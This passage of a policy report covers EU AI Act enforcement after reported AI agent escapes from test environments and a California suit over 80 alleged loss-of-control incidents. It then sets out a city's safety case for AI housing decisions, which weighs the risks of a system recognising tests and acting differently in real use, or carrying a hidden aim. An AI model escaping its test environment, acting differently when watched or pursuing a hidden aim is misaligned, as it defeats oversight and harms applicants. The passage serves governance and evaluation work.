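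The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be 600 million euros for a company with sales of 20 billion.

The Commission began using these powers in late August, when it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing,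 but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

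### What a city would need

Suppose a city wants an AI system to decide housing applications alone. Officials now wrongly refuse 6 percent of eligible applicants. None of the arrangements above would show whether the system does better, so the city has to build its own safety case. The main claim might be that, for one year, this version of the system can decide applications under the council's criteria without wrongly refusing a larger share of eligible people than officials do, in any group the council has named.

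| What the city has to establish | Evidence | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The council chose the criteria and their weights | A recorded public vote | The council |
| Each group gets no more wrongful refusals than before | Experts decide a sample of files without seeing the earlier decisions | Independent housing experts |
| The system treats like cases alike and notices relevant differences | Paired files, kept secret from the supplier | The same experts |
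| It behaves in use as it does in tests | Checks on real decisions, picked at random afterwards | The city's auditor |
| It has no harmful hidden aim | Examination of this exact version, including its training | An evaluator the supplier did not choose |
| The city can correct mistakes | Practice appeals and a tested way to stop the system | The housing department |

The results for small groups need the most care. Suppose the experts examine the system's decisions on 400 eligible people who have fled domestic violence, and officials' decisions on another 400. If the system wrongly refused 3 percent and the officials 6 percent, the difference would be 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points. With samples of 100, the margin would be about 5.7 points, and the city could not say which was better. A small city might have to combine its records with its neighbours'.

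The city should also run the system alongside its officials for a trial period, as suggested earlier. If the system makes errors on 2 percent of test files and 6 percent of real ones, in samples of 1,000 each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The system may have recognised the tests, or the test files may have been too tidy. Either way, the city should use the error rate from real claims.

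Mistakes are harder to correct on appeal in housing than in benefits, because a city cannot fairly take a flat back from a family that has moved in. If the city rents out 1,000 flats a year and expects the system to pass over the rightful tenant in 2 percent of cases, it could keep up to 20 flats in reserve for people who win appeals. Those flats would stand empty while other families waited, which is a drawback of letting the system decide alone.

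Evidence about hidden aims is the hardest to get. The city cannot inspect the supplier's training data unless the contract allows it, and the assessments at OpenAI cover models in training and internal use, not models deciding housing cases. But the city needs less of this evidence if it gives the system less power. A frozen version that can only read a file and return a decision could do harm mainly by deciding wrongly, and random checks can measure how often it does so, unless the fault is rare.

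After a year of good results, such a city could reasonably let the system approve clear claims on its own. It could then let the system also refuse claims on its own, if the results held for every named group and the appeals worked in practice. It should not yet hand the whole housing list to an agent that can contact landlords, change records and close files, because checks on individual decisions would miss much of what such an agent could do.
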